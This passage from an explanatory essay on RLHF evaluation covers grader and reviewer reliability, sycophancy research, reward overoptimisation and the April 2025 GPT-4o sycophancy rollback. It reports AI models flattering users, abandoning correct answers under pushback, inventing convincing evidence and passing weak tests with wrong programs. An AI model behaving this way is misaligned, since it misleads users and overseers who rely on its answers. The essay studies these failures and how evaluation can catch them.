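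Rewriting unclear criteria doesn't necessarily help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when researchers clarified the wording of rubrics without using human labels, AI graders agreed more with each other but no more with people. It also summarises earlier work in which adding examples and context, and checking each criterion separately, tended to improve agreement with people, while more complicated rubrics reduced it.

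*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests why better wording may not be enough. AI graders matched human raters most closely when a criterion described something visible in the text, and less closely when its meaning depended on what the raters knew from elsewhere. For example, people who mark essays by learners of English compare them with other learners' essays, but an AI grader given only the essay and the written scale has no such comparison to draw on. On such criteria, all but one of the AI graders differed from the human raters in the same direction, and the exception did so in four cases out of seven. The data can't separate this explanation from others, such as similar training or a tendency to avoid top marks.

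Adding more graders gives false reassurance if they share the same errors. Girish Nadkarni, who leads work on AI and health at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, raised a similar concern about HealthBench, where OpenAI's grader scores OpenAI's models. OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* reports that he said this "may hide errors shared by both model and grader".

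*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists other known faults of AI graders. They tend to favour text that resembles their own, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect which they choose. In one study it cites, two small graders gave nearly the same scores each time but agreed poorly with a panel of people. In another, a panel of small graders from different model families agreed with people better than one large grader did. Using graders from different families is therefore a sensible precaution, although it won't remove errors they all share.

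A grader can be more consistent than experts without being more accurate. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical study in which agreement was 0.47 for a panel of AI graders and 0.43 for clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They think the panel was probably more consistent but no better at judging, because missing information in a case limits models and clinicians alike.

AI graders can do much of the repetitive work that reviewers once did, particularly when an expert has written the criteria and each one covers something visible in the reply. For example, they can check whether thousands of replies to the fever question include a request for the boy's age. People still need to write the criteria or the reference answers, decide what an incomplete question calls for, and judge replies that are dangerous because of their tone or an omission nobody predicted. A developer can send experts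 the answers on which AI graders disagree, but it also needs them to mark a random sample of the rest, because graders that all make the same error will agree with each other.

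## Checking the reviewers' work and handling disagreement

Human reviewers need checking as much as AI graders do. A reviewer may miss that a long reply gives an adult dose, or click the wrong button at the end of a shift. Companies usually mix in test items with known answers, give some tasks to several people, have senior reviewers check a sample, and tell reviewers what they got wrong.

Test items work best for mistakes that nobody would defend. A company could insert a reply that recommends aspirin for a feverish four-year-old and see which reviewers fail to mark it as harmful. It couldn't fairly test them on whether a reply should ask a child's age first unless its guidelines answered that question. Test items therefore tend to be easier than the real work. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a man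 who rates content for the contracting firm Telus describes weekly quality-control tasks and says his training covers only ordinary cases.

Short tests are also an unreliable measure of accuracy. Another worker in the report was expected to be 97% accurate. If a company measured this with 20 test items, a reviewer would need a perfect score to pass, because 19 out of 20 is 95%. A reviewer who gets 97% of items right in the long run would pass just over half the time (0.97²⁰ = 0.54), while one who gets 90% right would pass 12% of the time.

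The quality of an audit depends on the auditor. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier told the researchers that a non-specialist had marked down one of their answers. Managers suggested that the specialist do more tasks to raise their average score instead of appealing. Other workers never learned why the company had rejected their work, and one asked how they could improve without knowing the reason.

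### Measuring agreement

When several people judge the same items, the simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose two reviewers compare 100 pairs of replies, each choosing the left-hand reply half the time, and agree on 73 pairs. Random choices would produce 50 agreements on average, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

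The correction for chance agreement matters more when one verdict is very common. If both reviewers mark 90% of replies as acceptable, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Raw agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

In 2022, the reviewers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate test group agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates high for such a complex task, and noted that researchers judging summaries in an earlier project had agreed 73% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, kappa, which corrects for chance, was about 0.45 for the first group and 0.55 for the test group. The test group hadn't taken the screening test, so screening can't fully explain the agreement.

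More recent figures vary. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental-health replies in 2025 agreed about as often as InstructGPT's reviewers had. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found weaker agreement in two public datasets, whose prompts came mostly from real users:

| Dataset | Pairs of replies | Reviewers per pair | Weighted kappa | Pairs with diverging preferences |
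|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | 0.268 | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 0.389 | 24% |

Preferences counted as diverging if reviewers disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them felt strongly. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the version used here penalises a disagreement between opposite ends 16 times as much as one between neighbouring steps. The prompts, replies and scales were all different, so these figures don't show that reviewers have become less reliable since 2022.

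An agreement rate also doesn't show whether disagreement is concentrated in some pairs or spread across all of them. Reviewers would agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, or if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. Even a perfect reward model could predict only 73% of individual choices in the first case, but it could predict 84% in the second. InstructGPT's reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices of reviewers it had learned from, which could be close to the limit or well short of it.

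### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

An agreement rate also can't show why reviewers disagreed about the fever question. Some may not have known that the dose depends on age, or they may have pictured the son differently.

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 disagreements from each dataset to work out what had caused them, and sorted the causes into ten categories. These were the most common, with some disagreements counted under more than one:

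| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserves 53 words or 356 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Told to "pretend" to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
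| Errors in a reply | A false statement that some reviewers miss or consider minor | 14% | 24% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Style of refusal | One refusal lectures the user and the other corrects a false assumption | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | How much physics to include when explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |

The remaining categories also concerned refusals. The researchers conclude that individual preferences, not reviewers' mistakes, influenced more than three-quarters of the disagreements.

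That conclusion is plausible but less certain than it sounds, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and replies. If a tired reviewer clicked at random on a pair whose replies differed in length, the researchers could mistake the resulting disagreement for a difference in taste. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more examples from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often assigned different causes to the same example.

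A company could also tell the reviewers who preferred the adult instructions that the dose depends on age, then ask whether they would change their choice. Giving some reviewers the same pair again a few weeks later would show how often they disagree with themselves.

### What a majority vote teaches the reward model

Before training a reward model, developers commonly reduce several judgements to one by taking the majority verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with models built on Llama 3 8B. One learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores, which run from 1 to 5, from the combined verdicts. This is how far apart it placed two replies on average:

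| Reviewers' verdicts | Gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The model treated strong disagreement more like a clear win than a tie. Reinforcement learning could then teach a chatbot to follow the majority's interpretation and ignore the other, even if reviewers had split three to two.

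Training on every judgement separately didn't solve the problem. The researchers measured how well each reward model could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model that rated each reply with a single number scored below 0.5.

They did better with a model that predicts an average and a spread for each reply. It treats the difference between the two replies' rewards as a bell curve, with the area under each part of the curve giving the probability of a verdict. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie, those up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and larger ones as a strong preference. Here are two invented cases in which B beats A by 1.0 on average:

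| Verdict | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | 16% | 40% |
| B slightly better | 68% | 20% |
| Tie | 16% | 17% |
| A slightly better | 0% | 12% |
| A much better | 0% | 11% |

An ordinary reward model could give the same score difference to a pair of answers that reviewers disagreed about and a pair on which they all agreed. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 at spotting disputed pairs, and it predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models. Another version, which predicted how reviewers' ratings would be distributed from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results are better than chance, but the models would still often miss a disputed pair or flag one on which everyone agreed.

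AI judges have a similar fault. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that reviewers disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. On a set of underspecified prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. A company that tests its chatbot this way could therefore give it a lower score for asking the boy's age.

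### Deciding what to do with the disagreement

Majority voting is simple and works well when reviewers make occasional, independent mistakes. If three reviewers each have an 80% chance of being right, their majority will be right 90% of the time. But voting reduces accuracy when most reviewers lack the knowledge to answer correctly. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 35% of the time. Using three reviewers also costs three times as much as using one.

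Keeping the spread of judgements costs just as much, but preserves the minority view. A developer could use the spread to find questions where the chatbot should cover two readings or ask which one the user meant. The spread doesn't help if it comes mainly from careless work, so the developer still needs the other checks.

Separate models for different groups work better for stable differences in taste than for medical questions. Each model has less data to learn from, and the developer has to know which one suits the user.

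Rewriting the guidelines is best when reviewers apply different rules to the same facts. If half of them penalise any refusal and the others reward caution, the company can decide when a refusal is appropriate and add examples. Agreement will probably rise, but only because the company has made that decision, so it should record the choice.

Some developers remove disputed pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement. That makes the labels cleaner, but it may also remove many of the questions from which a chatbot could learn to notice ambiguity. For the fever question, I would keep the pair, correct any reviewer who doesn't know about children's doses, and preserve the remaining disagreement about what "son" means.

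### Reviewers who use AI or choose badly on purpose

None of these methods helps much if the judgements aren't the reviewers' own. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. According to one document, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors. All three contractors interviewed said the rules forbid using AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One of them claimed that colleagues used AI "all the time".

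The documents tell the contractors who audit this work not to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable". Auditors aren't allowed to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue.

That is sensible, because any single clue will implicate honest people. Suppose ten of 100 reviewers use AI, and eight of them work fast, but so do nine of the 90 who don't use it. If speed were the only clue, nine of the 17 suspects would be innocent. The auditors must also not tell reviewers why they suspect AI, since this would help people hide it, but the secrecy makes it harder for an innocent reviewer to answer the accusation.

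Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that Cox's article contains no detailed reply from OpenAI and doesn't prove any damage to the company's models.

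A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating replies too. The company could detect both habits, but only if more than one person judges each pair of replies. If careful reviewers agree with each other on 73% of pairs, someone who chooses at random will agree with them on about 50%, and someone who always picks the reply they think is worse will agree with them on about 27%.

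### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Reviewers can also produce bad labels while doing what the company asks. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes how instructions changed in December 2024 for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. The contractors had skipped prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't.

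Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. If so, an inaccurate rating would distort a measurement without directly training the model. The note could also help Google discount the rating, if someone reads it. But a rater who can judge only the layout of an answer about a baby's fever can't tell whether its advice is safe.

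A GlobalLogic rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said managers told workers to ask Gemini, Google's own chatbot, when they didn't know something, and to move on after five minutes. OpenAI's contractors could lose their jobs for using a chatbot this way. People who reviewed replies from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, were already complaining about the speed of the work in 2023, according to Bloomberg interviews summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a former rater for other firms writes that they also had too little time for careful work.

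The union report gives some idea of how widespread these complaints are. The researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbots. Their median pay was $15 an hour, far below the rate reported for Project Lily. On the quality of their work, they said:

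| Subject | Responses |
|---|---|
| Training | 15% found it highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective |
| Standards for staying in good standing | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Time limits | 69% had to meet them, and more than half of those said they were often too short for accurate work |
| Tasks without adequate training | 46% received them at least several times a week, and another 37% at least once a month |

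The survey didn't use a random sample. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. The union also has an interest in the results, because it represents some of Google's contract workers and is campaigning for better conditions at GlobalLogic. In their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA told participants that the findings would support "worker organizations working to build worker power". The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) addressed the published report to policymakers. This doesn't make the answers false, but the percentages may not describe the whole workforce.

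In response to an earlier labour complaint involving GlobalLogic, Google told Fortune (2025) that the workers were employed by Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their employment conditions. Google added that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. It did not address whether five minutes is enough to check a medical answer, and the survey can't show this either because it measured workers' opinions rather than the accuracy of their labels.

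### How much wrong labels harm the model

Researchers can measure the harm more directly by reversing some of the choices in a dataset and training on the result. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the choices were reversed, although they became less confident.

A short calculation shows why. If a share P of reviewers prefers B to A, and a share η of all labels is reversed at random, the share of labels favouring B becomes (1 − η)P + η(1 − P). With P at 0.9, the Bradley–Terry model would learn these differences in score:

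| Labels reversed | Labels favouring B | B's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

B stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, so a test based only on which reply scores higher may show little damage. But B's lead shrinks much earlier, so the chatbot gets a weaker signal to change its behaviour. This may help explain why *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found, in experiments on summaries and dialogue, that the trained models' performance could be highly sensitive to the amount of noise. Filtering out doubtful data was the most effective remedy.

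Other researchers have tried correcting the labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference made a reward model significantly worse, and that reversing those pairs' labels improved it. In *RLTHF* (2025), the researchers reversed the human choices that differed from a model's, about 25% of one dataset and 20% of another. Models trained on the altered data improved more than those trained on the original choices.

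These results suggest that public datasets contain many mistakes, but using a model to correct them is risky when questions are ambiguous. A model that has learned to favor instructions for a child would treat a vote for the adult instructions as an error and reverse it. This would make the data look more consistent by removing the second reading.

Most experiments also use unrealistic mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing randomly chosen pairs as a standard procedure. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is more realistic because it also tests errors concentrated on pairs with similar scores, which people are more likely to confuse. Its noise-correcting methods still worked well when an average of 20% or 40% of labels were wrong.

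If one reviewer in 100 always chose the worse reply, and everyone did the same amount of work, that reviewer would make only about 1% of labels wrong. That is far below the error rates in these experiments, so the contractor's confession is weak evidence that any chatbot became worse. Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If 60% of reviewers don't know that a fever in a young baby can be serious and prefer a reply without the warning, the reward model will learn to score such replies higher. If such questions made up only 1% of the dataset, these mistakes would barely change the overall error rate.

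## When answers please reviewers but fail users

Careful reviewers can agree and still prefer the wrong reply, because they can reward only what they notice. In a reply about a child's fever, they will notice a kind tone, plenty of detail and a confident recommendation. These features often accompany good advice, since people who know a subject tend to write about it fully and confidently. A reward model trained on reviewers' choices therefore gives higher scores to replies that have them.

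During reinforcement learning, the chatbot could raise its score by giving more accurate medical advice, but it is often easier to make the same advice longer, warmer or more confident. Length, warmth or confidence then stops being a sign of quality. For example, a parent asking about a dose could treat a confident tone as evidence of knowledge if only knowledgeable writers used it, but not once training has made the chatbot sound sure of every dose.

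### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the parent had written, "My son has a fever. Half an adult tablet should be fine, shouldn't it?" A reply beginning "Yes, that should be fine" would please the parent but could endanger the child. Telling users what they want to hear in this way is called sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used four tests:

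| What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematics solution, and said they liked or disliked it | Praised the text more if the user liked it and less if the user disliked it |
| Challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often apologised for correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. |
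| Suggested a wrong answer, while admitting to being unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% in the case of Llama 2 |
| Named the wrong poet when asking about a famous poem | Often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the poet when asked |

In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this, it apologised and changed its answer to India.

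To find out whether human feedback had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these features to predict which reply people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a full reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

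Reinforcement learning can magnify even a slight preference. If two replies were otherwise equal and reviewers chose the one that agreed with the user 56% of the time, the model that best met the training objective under InstructGPT's settings would favour that reply by more than 160,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of this, and other features of the replies push the model in other directions.

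Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the effect of agreement, because the correction gave no details and may have lost points for being short. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

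Crowdworkers, too, usually preferred the explained correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't tell which reply was right, and the researchers hadn't let them look anything up. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers had no reason to feel flattered by these replies, because they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

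All five assistants are now obsolete, and results for later models are mixed. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, reported an overall sycophancy rate of 58% for versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions, but it counts changes towards a right answer as well as away from one. BrokenMath, which tests models with plausible but false mathematical claims, found that even the best model it tested was sycophantic in 29% of cases. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. In a 2026 survey of 106 experts, most agreed that sycophancy was serious, but they did not agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy.

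*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also suggests that reviewers do not simply reward flattery. It examined three collections of human choices, including the Anthropic data, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A reviewer is right to reward "Yes, that's the right dose" when the dose is correct, but the chatbot may learn from this to agree even when the user is wrong.

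The same paper cites research in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about their relationships. Nobody can check such advice against a reference answer, so agreeing with the user may do more harm there than in questions about rice.

### Length and a confident tone

A wrong dose is more dangerous when it sounds authoritative. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes reviewers miss mistakes. They gave several models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the results. Because the instruction might change the true number of errors, the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of replies marked as containing a factual error were:

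| Tone of the reply | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in exactly the wrong order. Cautious replies had the fewest errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowdworkers thought they had the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels may be biased, but a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to explain by bias alone.

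People who gave the replies an overall score from 1 to 5 also favoured confident ones. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This may be partly because better replies sound more assertive. In a separate experiment with 900 replies, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered it much less. If reviewers treat medical questions the same way, they will score a chatbot lower for declining to name a dose than for naming the wrong one.

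Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Longer replies also got higher scores, until they became repetitive. The extra words may be useful, as with the warning about babies. But a model can easily add length, and a reviewer may not check every added sentence. Hosking and colleagues cite a comparison of answers to programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers who ran the comparison attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

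### When evaluators approve wrong answers

These studies show that reviewers have biases, but not that training teaches a model to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after RLHF.

One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and weren't told which version of the model they were judging.

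RLHF barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved of the answers more often. On questions that both versions got wrong, they were much more likely to accept the later version's answer:

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
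| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but the later version's was more convincing. In one case, the later version supported a wrong answer with made-up figures, and an evaluator commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Wrong programs became harder to read and still passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent about as long on the later version's work as on the earlier version's, so they hadn't become lazier.

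The story results have a serious weakness, however. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that, for about 86% to 88% of questions, the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Neither model could learn which answers were right, so training could reward almost nothing except better-sounding arguments.

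The critics repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that training software commonly cuts off long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate reviewers who don't have time to check a long source.

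Given the critique, the original result is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it still suggests what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth. Reviewers who judge an answer that confidently gives a dose for a boy of unknown age are in a similar position, because they can't tell whether the dose is right for him.

### When more training makes answers worse

Even if reviewers judged every reply perfectly, the reward model would copy their judgement imperfectly, which makes overoptimisation possible. Early in training, replies that score higher tend to be better. Later, scores keep rising while real quality levels off and then falls.

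Comparing a reward model's scores with the real quality of answers would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It supplied the preference labels for training other reward models, and its scores counted as real quality. The researchers could then compare its scores with theirs as they selected more strongly for answers the trained models scored highly.

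One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in real quality follows this curve:

real quality = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes overtake the improvement. (This β is not the penalty used in training.) The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α / 2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5:

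| d | KL divergence | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

At d = 10, the improvement is gone, even though the learned reward may be higher than ever. A developer watching only that reward would have no reason to stop at d = 5.

For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n to improve answers and to overoptimise them. Penalising drift from the starting model didn't measurably improve the real quality of answers at a given divergence.

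DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained small reward models on choices made by a much larger one. Performance grew roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever was smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K passes log M, allowing more divergence brings no gain. Log M is 9.2 with 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 with a million. If nothing else changes, a hundred times as much data raises the limit on performance by only about 22%.

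All these experiments treated a model's judgements as the truth, so they measure how far a learned reward departs from the model it was trained to copy, but can't show where that model is wrong. A company can detect ordinary overoptimisation by asking reviewers to compare new answers. But if the reviewers prefer answers that confidently give the wrong dose, their ratings may keep rising along with the learned reward.

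### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, showed how such a fault can reach users even when a company's tests look good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

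One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how adding a reasonable signal can reverse the result. Suppose the parent asks whether half an adult tablet is fine, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

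| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the boy's age first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Agrees with the parent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Neither signal has changed, but at the higher weight training favours the dangerous reply. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real weights.

Before release, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts without real users. The company then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. The results suggested that users liked the update.

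Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

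OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

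By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account, from 2 May, lists the added thumbs signal among several changes that may have contributed. It also says that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but gives no evidence that they did so generally. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but neither account proves how much of the problem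 it explains.

OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

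It also said it would change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

### What each test could catch

Each of OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a different reason:

| Test | What it is good at finding | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Known faults, measured the same way for every version | No test required for release measured sycophancy. |
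| Expert trials | Unfamiliar faults, including changes in tone that are hard to define | Some testers felt uneasy, but they hadn't identified the fault or shown how common it was. |
| A/B tests | Whether users like a version and how they use it | Users liked it, and OpenAI took this as a good sign. |

An A/B test is especially poor at detecting sycophancy because it uses the same kind of evidence that may have caused the problem. If training rewards thumbs-up clicks and the company then tests the model by counting them, a model that flatters people will pass.

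Averages also hide rare harm. Suppose a model dangerously encourages a user in one of every 1,000 conversations. A trial with 10,000 conversations would contain about ten such cases, too few to noticeably change an average approval rate. According to OpenAI, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. If each had one conversation, there would be 500,000 such cases a week.

Expert trials came closest to catching the fault. But testers often dislike a new tone for no good reason, and a company that stopped a release every time this happened would release very little. The testers' unease would have been more useful if it had prompted a specific test. Once someone says a model feels too agreeable, a researcher can give the model the same poem twice, once with "I wrote this" and once with "I did not write this", and compare its comments. Sharma and colleagues had published test sets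 of this kind in 2023.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is **length correction**, in which the developer reduces the reward for longer replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested it on DPO-style training. The correction changed the balance between quality and drift, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that the model could still exploit other features. A length penalty can also remove useful content, such as the warning about babies, if the penalty lowers the reward more than the content raises it.

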